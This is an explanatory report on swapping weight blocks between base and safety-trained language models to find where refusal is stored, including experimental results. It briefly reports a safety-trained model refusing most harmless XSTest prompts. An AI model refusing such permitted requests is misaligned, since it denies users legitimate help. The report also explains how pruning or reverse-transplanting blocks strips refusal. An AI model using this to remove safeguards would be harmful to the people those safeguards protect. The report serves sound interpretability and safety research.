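# What swapping parameter blocks between base and fine-tuned models can reveal about where safety training acts

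## Background: base models, safety training and the parts that can be swapped

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, several billion numbers that developers set by training in stages. They first train the network on a large amount of text, then on examples of the behaviour they want. This later training includes safety training, in which developers train the model to refuse requests for help in doing harm.

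Safety training changes a model's weights but not its design, so every weight in the safety-trained model has a counterpart in the model from before that training, which this report calls the base model. Elsewhere, "base" often means a model fresh from its first training on raw text, but the base model in a swap experiment may have had much other training too. Because the weights match up, a researcher can copy some of them from one model into the other and check whether refusal behavior transfers. A block is any set of weights the researcher chooses to copy, and a hybrid is a model with blocks from both.

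### Inside a transformer layer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as two additions:

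h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and h″ the stream as it leaves. Attn is the attention sublayer, and MLP is the multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward sublayer. (The equations omit a step that rescales the vector before each sublayer.) Each sublayer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the vector at the top of the stack equals the original token's vector plus the outputs of all the sublayers. A final matrix converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. Because the vector is a sum, it makes sense to speak of one part's contribution, but the contributions aren't independent, since each sublayer's output depends on what the earlier ones have added.

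Attention moves information between positions in the text. It consists of parallel heads, each of which multiplies the stream at every position by query, key and value matrices. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the other position's value the head collects. An output matrix then converts the result into a vector the same size as the stream's. In this way, a head might carry information from the word "poison" in the middle of a request to the last position, where the answer begins.

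The MLP works on each position separately. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for the gated version in Llama-style models, which has three matrices:

MLP(x) = down · [SiLU(gate · x) ⊙ (up · x)]

The gate and up matrices each expand the vector to several times its length. SiLU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry. The down matrix brings the product back to the width of the stream. Each entry of the product is a neuron. Its gate and up weights determine which inputs activate it, and its down weights determine what it adds to the stream.

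So each layer has seven matrices. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, and the sizes of the matrices follow from them:

| Matrix | Sublayer | Weights per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Attention | 16.8 million |
| Key | Attention | 4.2 million |
| Value | Attention | 4.2 million |
| Output | Attention | 16.8 million |
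| Gate | MLP | 58.7 million |
| Up | MLP | 58.7 million |
| Down | MLP | 58.7 million |

The MLP holds about 4.2 times as many weights as attention. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, the ratio is about 6.9, based on the dimensions listed in *Reviser* (2026). Swapping all the MLPs therefore replaces far more weights than swapping all the attention, and if the MLP swap has a larger effect, this difference in size probably explains part of it.

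The copied blocks vary in size. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied all the attention matrices, all the MLP matrices, runs of whole layers, and the MLPs of four consecutive layers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied blocks as small as single heads and single neurons. For a head, they copied only the query and output weights, because in many current models several heads share one set of keys and values, so copying a key matrix would also change the other heads that use it.

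### From pretraining to refusal

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not consistently answer questions, let alone decline them.

Supervised fine-tuning continues in the same way on prompts paired with good answers. In preference training, people or another model mark which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

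Safety training uses these same techniques with different data. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek's reasoning models, which often complied with harmful requests. They collected plainly harmful requests and jailbreak prompts (harmful requests disguised to try to get past a refusal). They had the large DeepSeek-R1 model reason about each one under an instruction to refuse where the risk was clear, and kept only the responses that contained an explicit refusal. That left about 10,000 examples for the plain requests and 5,000 for the jailbreak prompts, and they fine-tuned the smaller models on these in a single pass.

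Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, propose that safety training adds little to a model. They argue that a model able to carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge to do so, and that safety training only teaches it to choose between fulfilling and refusing the request, along with some stock wording for the refusal. To test this, they appended either the opening of a refusal or the opening of a compliant answer to harmful requests. In safety-trained models, the internal state for the bare request was closer to the state for the refusing version, while in models without safety training it was closer to the state for the compliant one. They concede that this evidence is necessary for their hypothesis but not sufficient to establish it.

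They then infer that a small set of units should be enough for such a simple choice. This inference is weaker, because training could spread a yes-or-no decision thinly over millions of weights. In their own measurements, the safety-trained model's preference for the refusing version appears at every depth, including the early layers.

### The weight difference

Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. The weight difference is then

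Δθ = θ(safety-trained) − θ(base)

Adding all of Δθ to the base model gives the safety-trained model exactly. Copying one block adds only that block's entries of Δθ.

Δθ is usually small. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured its overall size relative to the starting weights for 13 pairs of models. It was 0.7 to 0.8 per cent for two supervised fine-tuning runs and 0.04 to 0.5 per cent for three reinforcement learning runs. It reached 11.9 per cent for one heavy distillation run, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs.

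The share of weights that fine-tuning changes is less settled. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of weights unchanged, against 6 to 15 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98 per cent of the weights of Qwen3-14B changed under either method. Part of the disagreement may lie in what counts as a change, since Yu and colleagues ignore any shift of 0.00001 or less. The training recipe also matters, as one of their three reinforcement-learning runs left only 35 per cent of weights unchanged. None of these studies looked specifically at safety training. For a short supervised run like RealSafe-R1's, a small Δθ that touches most of the weights seems most likely. A list of changed weights would then reveal almost nothing about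 where refusal sits, which is a good reason to swap blocks and observe the effect.

Δθ also reflects all the training that separates the two models, whether or not it concerned safety. For one of their pairs, Zong and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B as the base model but describe the safety-trained model as a fine-tune of the instruct variant, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. If the base model was the plain pretrained version, Δθ for that pair includes the effects of all of Meta's instruction training as well as those of the later safety data.

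### Why the blocks fit

Two models of the same architecture have matrices of the same shapes, so a block copied from one to the other will always run, but its output may not be useful. The MLP in layer 8 of a safety-trained model, for example, has weights that respond to particular directions in the residual stream. When that MLP is copied into the base model, the base model's layers produce the stream. The MLP can work as it did before only if a given direction carries roughly the same information in both models. This is likely, because safety training starts from the base model's weights and does not move them far.

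There is fair evidence that blocks from a base model and its fine-tuned version fit together in practice. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared internal states before and after supervised fine-tuning in OLMo2-32B, an open model. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same geometry, the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the end. They also swapped groups of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of the 13-billion-weight OLMo2 model. The hybrids still worked: scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.001 or 0.002 for swaps in the first and last fifths of the network and rose by 0.003 for the middle. However, a nearly unchanged knowledge score does not show that a swap carries over any trained behaviour, and the drop in similarity near the output suggests that late blocks fit less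 well than early ones.

Work on combining models gives similar evidence. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can be averaged in any proportion without a loss of performance. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), other research from 2020 found the same even when the shared starting point was only partly trained. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that combines the middle layers of a mathematics specialist with the outer layers of a language specialist. The paper tested averaged layers as a buffer where the two sets meet and found no significant benefit. Its explanation was that brief fine-tuning had not moved the specialists' internal spaces far apart.

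Swapping parameter blocks would not work between two models trained from different random starting weights, even if they had the same architecture and behaved identically. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) explains that rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix to match changes what each coordinate means but leaves the outputs the same. Shuffling the neurons of an MLP can also leave the outputs unchanged. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) adds that, inside an attention head, a change to the query matrix can cancel out a change to the key matrix, so combining a query matrix from one model with a key matrix from another may produce meaningless scores. Training from scratch does not favour any one of these equivalent versions. If one model represents danger along the first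 axis of its residual stream and another along the fiftieth, a block moved from the first model to the second will respond to the wrong thing.

Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch and averaged their weights. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose as much as 4.35 above what the two models' own losses would suggest. After the researchers aligned the models by rotation and reordering, the excess was 0.41. They didn't test block swaps, but mismatched coordinates would cause errors in swaps too.

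### Measuring refusal and over-refusal

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers take these requests from standard collections such as AdvBench and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts on topics such as violence, deception and hate. A model that declines everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. They test this with harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest pair harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar wording, and OR-Bench has only harmless prompts.

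RealSafe-R1 shows why refusals on safe prompts also need to be measured. In the 7-billion-weight version, safety training raised full refusals on XSTest from 35.5 to 98.0 per cent for unsafe prompts and from 8.4 to 88.8 per cent for safe ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the general increase on safe prompts as slight, which is hard to reconcile with this result, though the 32-billion-weight version refused far fewer safe prompts, at 18.8 per cent. Zong and colleagues use the 7-billion version as one of the two safety-trained models in their experiments. A block taken from it may transfer a general reluctance to answer as much as any ability to recognise harm.

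Zong and colleagues read every answer themselves and counted only explicit rejections on grounds of harm as refusals, so evasive or garbled replies did not qualify. This rule is sensible for hybrids, which may fail to give a harmful answer simply because the swap has damaged them. But reading by hand keeps samples small. Their main tests had at most 30 prompts each, so one answer shifts the refusal rate by at least 3.3 percentage points. They kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered. Other researchers have a second language model grade answers against written criteria. This makes it possible to grade thousands of answers, but any mistakes the grading model makes affect the results.

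### The comparison with brain damage

Neuropsychology has long faced the same kind of problem. It infers what parts of the brain do from the abilities patients lose when those parts are damaged (lesions). In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described a man who seemed to understand speech but could say little except "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe and concluded that this region was responsible for producing speech. A block swap follows the same logic, changing one part of a model while leaving the others alone to see which abilities change. The nearest thing to a lesion is pruning, which deletes units. When Li and Kim pruned 1.3 per cent of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average rate at which it complied with harmful requests rose from 10 to 66 per cent, while its average score on ordinary tasks fell by little more than a point. A swap is gentler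 because it replaces a part with a working one from a sibling model. Unlike a lesion, it can also be used in both directions, either to remove what training added to a part or to put the trained part into a model that never had it.

Knowing where safety training acts could help people protect, repair or monitor the parts of a model that carry safety. Li and Kim froze the units they had identified as critical to safety while they fine-tuned a model for new tasks, and report that it kept its safety behaviour. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) proposes moving selected layers and sublayers between specialist models, so that safety learned in one language can make up for its absence in another. Barez and colleagues discuss monitoring a model's internals for signs of trouble. All three approaches need safety to be carried by a distinct part of the model, but Barez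 and colleagues warn that a model may encode refusal in a complex way across many layers and components. If so, freezing a few units protects only some of what produces refusal, and a monitor on one component can miss a failure in the others.

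## What a swap tests: sufficiency, necessity and exclusive function

Someone who concludes from a swap experiment that safety training acts in, say, the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 could mean that the weights there changed the most during training, that copying them into the base model is enough to make it refuse, that the safety-trained model needs them in order to refuse, or that those MLPs handle only refusal. These claims call for different experiments, and one can be true while the rest are false. An engineer who wants to add refusal to a model by copying weights needs a block that is sufficient for it, while one who wants to protect refusal by freezing weights needs to know which blocks are necessary.

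### Localization and dedication

Neuropsychologists had to draw similar distinctions. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber discussed the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, separates two questions that this finding leaves open: whether visual discrimination depends on the temporal lobes and no other area (localization), and whether the temporal lobes are used only for visual discrimination (dedication).

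Karl Lashley's work on rats, published in 1930, shows that a function can depend on a specific brain region without being that region's only function. Rats that had learned to discriminate brightness lost the habit when Lashley damaged the area striata, a visual region of the cortex, but kept it when he damaged any other area. Destroying the area striata also abolished a maze habit, but so did destroying any other area of the same size. Brightness discrimination is therefore localized in the area striata, but that region isn't dedicated to it, because the maze habit depends on the whole cortex.

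Lashley also found that any lesion covering more than 15 per cent of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while lesions of up to 50 per cent left a simpler maze habit unaffected. The complex habit was more fragile, but a researcher who tested both habits in a rat with a 30 per cent lesion might wrongly conclude that the missing tissue was specifically for complex mazes.

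Teuber concluded that a large lesion may have a specific effect, which depends on its location, and a general effect, which may depend on its size. Size could also confound a comparison between swapping all the MLPs and swapping all the attention sublayers, which are much smaller. It is fairer to compare blocks of equal size, such as the four-layer MLP blocks that Zong and colleagues copied one at a time.

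### The hybrid formula

Every hybrid fits one formula:

θ(γ) = θ(base) + γ ⊙ Δθ

Here γ is a mask with one entry for each weight. The entry is 1 if the weight comes from the safety-trained model and 0 if it comes from the base model. The symbol ⊙ again means entry-by-entry multiplication. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula for ordinary fine-tuning and calls the operation grafting.

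A transplant copies a block from the safety-trained model into the base model, so its mask is 1 on that block and 0 elsewhere. A reverse transplant copies a block from the base model into the safety-trained model, so its mask is 0 on that block and 1 elsewhere. If R is the refusal rate on harmful prompts, each kind of swap gives a score for block b:

sufficiency of b = [R(b only) − R(none)] / [R(all) − R(none)]

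necessity of b = [R(all) − R(all but b)] / [R(all) − R(none)]

The words in brackets indicate which weights come from the safety-trained model. Suppose the base model refuses 10 per cent of harmful prompts and the safety-trained model refuses 90 per cent. If transplanting block b raises the base model's rate to 50 per cent, the sufficiency of b is 40/80, or 0.5. If reverse-transplanting b lowers the safety-trained model's rate to 70 per cent, its necessity is 20/80, or 0.25.

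Reverse-transplanting b produces the same hybrid as transplanting everything except b, so the necessity of b is 1 minus the sufficiency of all the other weights together. Zong and colleagues ran only transplants, but their results also give an estimate of necessity. Their hybrid with safety-trained attention is nearly the same as a safety-trained model with its MLPs reverse-transplanted. They tested it on 100 harmful prompts, chosen so that the safety-trained model refused all of them and the base model refused none. The hybrid refused 8, so the MLPs and the few weights that belong to neither sublayer together have a necessity of about 0.92 on those prompts.

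This calculation can't be done for their four-layer blocks, because they never copied everything except one block. They still suggest that refusal is brittle because a small subset of weights is responsible for much of it, so changing that subset could greatly alter safety. That is a claim about necessity, which transplanting single blocks can't support.

Sufficiency usually comes in degrees. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes copying one attention head's matrices from a later stage of a model's training into an earlier one, a low point at which the model did worse than chance on a task. The measure was a difference between output scores, positive when the model favours the right answer. The transplant closed 35.3, 67.9 and 40.5 per cent of the gap between the two stages in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights respectively. In the smallest model, it moved the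 average difference from −0.753 to +0.849, and 68.7 per cent of answers were then right. Accuracy and refusal rates count only the answers that cross a threshold, so a partial effect can look large if many prompts sit near the threshold and can vanish if few do.

Both scores hold only for the prompts tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that when an intervention on a model's internal state changes refusal, the result supports a claim about that intervention's effect under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks.

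Reverse transplants need an extra control because a swap that damages the model will also reduce its refusals. Zong and colleagues count only explicit rejections as refusals. That rule is cautious in a transplant, but in a reverse transplant every garbled reply would count as a lost refusal, making the block look more necessary than it is. Testing the hybrid on harmless tasks would reveal the damage.

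Deleting a block also tests necessity, but unlike a swap, it removes what the block did before safety training as well as what safety training added. A pruning experiment like Li and Kim's can therefore identify units that refusal needs even if safety training never changed them. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives the mathematics for a similar contrast. Suppose a component contributes β × α to the output, where α is its activation. Replacing α with its value from another run changes the output by β times the difference between the two values, while deleting the component changes it by β times the current value. Without further assumptions, neither change limits the size of the other.

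### One direction of swapping is not enough

A toy model with two blocks, A and B, shows why researchers need both directions. In the AND version, the model refuses a harmful request only if both blocks come from the safety-trained model. In the OR version, it refuses if at least one of them does.

| Safety-trained blocks | How to make the hybrid | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | Answers | Answers |
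| A | Transplant A, or reverse-transplant B | Answers | Refuses |
| B | Transplant B, or reverse-transplant A | Answers | Refuses |
| A and B | Safety-trained model | Refuses | Refuses |

In the AND version, each block is necessary but neither is sufficient alone. A researcher who ran only transplants would see both fail and might conclude that neither block was involved in refusal. In the OR version, neither block is necessary because either is sufficient alone, so a researcher who ran only reverse transplants might reach the same wrong conclusion.

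Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use these gates to explain a related method, which replaces a model's activations from one run with those from another. They expect AND patterns where one component depends on the output of an earlier one, and OR patterns where components work in parallel, as with attention heads that take over when others fail.

Swapping single blocks in both directions can still miss blocks that produce refusal together. Suppose a model has three blocks and refuses whenever at least two of them are safety-trained. Transplanting one safety-trained block into the base model doesn't cause refusal, because one is too few, and reverse-transplanting one base block into the safety-trained model doesn't remove refusal, because two safety-trained blocks remain. Every block scores zero on both tests, although the three together account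 for all of the refusal. Only swapping several blocks at once would show this.

The gate may also change from prompt to prompt. For example, each of two trained blocks might add 1 to a warning signal, with the model refusing when the signal reaches 2. If a blatant request already produces a signal of 1 in the base model, either block is enough to cause refusal, so the blocks act as an OR gate. If a subtle request starts at 0, refusal needs both blocks, so they act as an AND gate. Results from a test set with only one kind of request would be misleading about the other.

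### Resetting layers to their starting weights

Before anyone applied weight swapping to refusal, researchers used it to find out what layers do. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers and saved each network's random initial weights. After training, they reset one layer to its initial weights, left the others alone and measured the error without retraining. This is a reverse transplant in which the base model is an untrained network. They called a layer critical if resetting it ruined performance, and ambient if resetting it made almost no difference.

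Many layers were ambient. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. ResNet-152, a much deeper network, misclassified 8.54 per cent of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Resetting a single block of layers, other than the first block in each stage, raised this to 8.74 per cent on average.

The choice of replacement weights made a large difference. Replacing any one layer's weights in the digit network with new random weights, instead of the layer's own starting weights, reduced accuracy to chance. The rest of the network had presumably adapted to the particular random weights that each layer started with. This supports using the base model's block as the replacement in a safety experiment, because the safety-trained model's other layers developed alongside it.

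Zhang and colleagues also reset several layers together and found OR-like redundancy. In a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers, any single layer above the first could be reset to its starting weights without serious harm, but resetting all of them at once did serious harm. Resetting every other layer worked much better, and with well-chosen groups, about half the layers could be reset together. Showing that each layer is dispensable alone therefore doesn't show that they are all dispensable together.

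In a further experiment they held the redundant-looking blocks of ResNet-152 at their random starting weights throughout training. The error was 9.17 per cent, far lower than when they reset many such blocks after normal training. So the network could have been trained nearly as well without changing those blocks, but the normally trained network did rely on some of them. A swap experiment can therefore show that a block is necessary in one trained model, but another model might refuse just as reliably without the same block.

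Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, turned the division into critical and ambient layers into a scale. They moved the weights of one matrix or convolution along the straight line between its initial value θ⁰ and its final value θᶠ:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ

This is the hybrid formula with a mask entry that can take any value from 0 to 1. They then defined the criticality of that set of weights as

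μ = min [α² ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²]

The double bars are the distance between the final and initial weights, and σ is the size of random noise added to the weights. The minimum is taken over values of α and σ between 0 and 1 that keep the average training error below a chosen limit. If the error stays below that limit when the weights move most of the way back to their initial values and a lot of noise is added, α is small, σ is large and criticality is low. Because all the other weights keep their trained values, criticality is a graded measure of necessity. It was meant to predict which network designs would do well on new images, and the sum of the criticalities ranked designs better than earlier measures did.

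*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* extended the measure to image models fine-tuned from pretrained weights, which is closer to how a safety-trained model relates to its base model. Criticality rose from the input towards the output, which fits the view that early layers hold general features and later ones hold features specific to the new task. The models classified chest X-rays, drawings and photographs, so the result is only weak evidence about where to expect refusal in a language model.

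### Rewinding and the search for memorized examples

Researchers can also rewind a layer to its weights from partway through training. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, used this method to test a common belief that image classifiers memorize odd examples in their last few layers. Part of the evidence for this belief was that the network's answer for a mislabelled image could be read from its internal states only in the final layers.

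Maini and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the training images a wrong label, which a network could reproduce only by memorizing it. The network reproduced fewer than 20 per cent of these labels until the thirtieth pass through the data. Yet when the researchers reset the finished network's final layers to their weights from before that point, it still gave most of the memorized labels, so it did not depend on what those layers had learned since. The critical layers differed between network designs but were much the same for memorized images as for ordinary ones.

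In a stricter follow-up test, they reset one layer completely, froze the rest of the network and retrained the layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the memorized wrong labels, although the retraining used none of those images. The other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels, so the last layers were not the only place where they were stored. The last layers could still have held a spare copy, in an OR arrangement.

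Maini and colleagues point out that a failure in this test would prove little, because retraining may reach a different solution. During retraining of one layer in a digit-recognition network, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70 per cent but ended below 10 per cent.

They then looked for memorization in individual neurons. They deleted the most important neurons one by one until the network's answer changed, which took 5.1 deletions on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for an ordinary one. These neurons were scattered over many layers, so a behaviour can depend on very few neurons without being confined to one layer. If refusal is like this, swapping whole layers will make it look more diffuse than it is.

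### Why distance moved is a poor guide

Measuring Δθ takes far less work than building and testing hybrids, but in the experiments on image networks, how far a block had moved was a poor guide to its importance. Zhang and colleagues saw no obvious relation in their digit network between how far a layer had moved and how much resetting it harmed performance. In VGG16, a larger image network, the typical movement per weight tracked criticality, but the largest movement of any single weight did not. Chatterji and colleagues found that critical and non-critical parts were similar both in distance moved and in the spectrum of their weight matrices, which describes how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

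A little calculus explains why. Let F be some smooth measure of the model's tendency to refuse. For small changes in the weights,

change in F ≈ g₁Δθ₁ + g₂Δθ₂ + …

where each g is the sensitivity of F to one weight. A weight that moves by 0.01 where the sensitivity is 2 contributes 0.02. A weight that moves by only 0.001 where the sensitivity is 500 contributes 0.5. The contributions can also have opposite signs and cancel. Distance counts the movements and ignores the sensitivities, so a block can travel a long way in directions that have no effect on refusal.

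The optimizer can weaken the link further. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, divides each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with little influence on the training objective can move about as far as one with a lot.

Knowing which examples changed a layer's weights also doesn't show whether the network needs that layer to remember them. Maini and colleagues found that mislabelled images, though only a tenth of the data, contributed about as much to the gradients as all the other images together. This was true in every layer, including layers that the trained network could lose without forgetting the mislabelled images.

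### What an optimized mask shows

Panigrahi and colleagues had the same problem with a language model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 text-classification tasks, then made a grafted model by copying into the pretrained model only the weights that had changed most. The grafted model did poorly when they copied very few weights, so they searched for a better selection. They started with the weights that had changed most and used a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each weight, which set how much of its fine-tuning change to copy. They then adjusted all these numbers over 100 steps to reduce the grafted model's error on the task.

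The resulting masks covered fewer than 8,500 weights, at most 0.01 per cent of the total. In the larger of the two training settings, the grafted models kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The grafted model scored 92.4 per cent on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 92.3 per cent for the fine-tuned model. It scored 84.7 per cent on judging whether a sentence answers a question, compared with 88.0 per cent for the fine-tuned model.

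This shows that some tiny region suffices, but not that fine-tuning stored the skill there. There are more than 10^37,000 ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million, and the search uses the task's own examples to find a choice that works, which is itself a kind of training. Many other regions might have worked too.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how misleading optimization can be. It starts from an earlier method that selects 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, because a simple classifier can tell true answers from false ones using those heads' outputs. Shifting the outputs along a direction calculated from the same data improved truthfulness much more at these heads than at 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). When Wang and Veitch instead optimized the shifts by training, random heads often did as well as the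 selected ones, and both came close to the result of fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five matched that result alone.

A mask search has less freedom than Wang and Veitch's edits, which could take any values, because a mask can only choose between two existing values for each weight. The search also does not always succeed. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, they found no small region that worked well unless they had penalized total movement during training. A successful mask therefore reveals something about how fine-tuning distributed its changes. The result also depends on the optimizer, and a small region found in one safety-trained model may have no counterpart in another.

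Their tests on biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, show that parameters can be capable of carrying a skill even if ordinary fine-tuning doesn't put it there. When only the biases were free to change during fine-tuning, the model reached 87.8 per cent on the question-answering task, almost as good as full fine-tuning. But copying the biases from a normally fine-tuned model into the pretrained one did not transfer the skill, so ordinary fine-tuning had put it elsewhere.

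Other methods have the same weakness. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how replacing part of an activation can change the output through a direction that does not reflect the model's own computation. That direction may combine a component that tracks the concept but does not affect later layers with an unrelated component that does. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) adds that a successful edit does not show that the edited component was necessary or that it was the best one to edit.

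Two experiments would make an optimized mask for refusal more convincing. The first is to copy the base model's values for the masked weights into the safety-trained model and see whether it stops refusing. The second is to repeat the search with those weights excluded. If a separate region works equally well, the first region's role in refusal is not exclusive. The search would also have to include harmless prompts, to avoid selecting weights that make the model refuse those too.

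### Testing for exclusive function

Sufficiency and necessity scores measure only refusal, so a block that scores 1 on both may also affect other things. To find out, researchers have to measure other abilities and behaviors, including over-refusal, in the same hybrids.

A swap can only partly settle Teuber's dedication question. A reverse transplant inserts the base model's working block, so whatever the block did before safety training continues. If refusal disappears and nothing else changes, this shows that the *change* safety training made to the block serves only refusal. The block itself may have many other functions, and freezing it to protect refusal would restrict further learning in all of them.

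The best evidence here for dedicated changes comes from Panigrahi and colleagues, who fine-tuned one model on eight datasets at once and searched for a separate mask for each. The masks overlapped very little, and each graft helped mainly with its own task and a few similar ones, such as two datasets on sentiment. Sometimes the benefit went only one way, as when the graft for one paraphrase-recognition dataset helped with another but not the reverse. However, each search rewarded success on a single task, so it did not favor including weights that mattered only for the others. That will have made the regions look somewhat more specialized than the changes were.

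In the easiest version of this test, a reverse transplant removes refusal and leaves a score on general knowledge unchanged. This may simply mean that refusal is more fragile than general knowledge, as the complex maze habit was in Lashley's experiments. Teuber's remedy was to look for a second lesion with the opposite effect, and he called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

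## Transplanting refusal: the experiments and their numbers

The most direct evidence comes from Zong and colleagues, who copied weights between the models in each of two pairs and counted how often the hybrids refused. In the DeepSeek pair, the base model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers, and the safety-trained model is RealSafe-R1-7B. In the Llama pair, which has 32 layers, they list Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and pair it with saferlhf_ultra_sft, a Llama model that a developer fine-tuned on a safety dataset.

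### The prompts and the filter

Zong and colleagues drew harmful requests from three collections, TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench. They kept up to 30 requests per collection, all of which only the safety-trained model had refused. This filter fixes R(none) at 0 and R(all) at 1, so a block's sufficiency is the share of requests that the hybrid refuses, such as 0.63 if it refuses 19 of 30.

The filter removes prompts that both models treat alike, but it also makes the two original models look more consistently different than they are. The models generated answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes word choice partly random, so a model may answer a borderline request once and refuse it the next time. Some borderline requests will have passed the filter by luck. The unmodified base model would probably refuse a few of them on a second run, so a hybrid that refuses 2 or 3 of 30 prompts may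 refuse no more often than the base model does. Running both original models again on the filtered prompts would measure this effect.

Each pair has its own set of filtered prompts, so counts of 19 in one pair and 21 in the other don't mean the two transplants were equally strong. The harmless prompts went through the same filter, so the over-refusal counts measure how many of the trained model's mistakes a transplant carries over. For the Llama pair, only 5 harmless requests from TwinPrompt and 18 from SGXSTest passed the filter.

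### MLPs against attention

Zong and colleagues began with large transplants. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 for each collection, and out of 100 for a larger set they built only for the DeepSeek pair.

| Weights copied | DeepSeek: TwinPrompt | DeepSeek: SGXSTest | DeepSeek: AdvBench | DeepSeek: larger set (of 100) | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
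| All MLPs | 19 | 17 | 27 | 61 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MLP transplant produced more refusals than the attention transplant every time. On the larger set, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the refusal rate is 51 to 70 per cent for the MLPs and 4 to 15 per cent for attention. These intervals are a little too narrow, because Zong and colleagues made the prompts by joining listed actions to randomly drawn openings, so some of the 100 may share an action. The gap is still far too wide to be chance, although the MLPs also hold several times as many weights. The MLP transplant also produced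 more over-refusal, with 33 refusals on 100 harmless prompts against 2 for attention.

Attention also matters, but safety-trained attention seems to add much to refusal only when the MLPs are safety-trained too. The hybrid with safety-trained MLPs, which is nearly the safety-trained model with base attention, refused 61 prompts rather than 100. Attention and the few leftover weights therefore have a necessity of about 0.39, whereas attention alone has a sufficiency of only 0.08.

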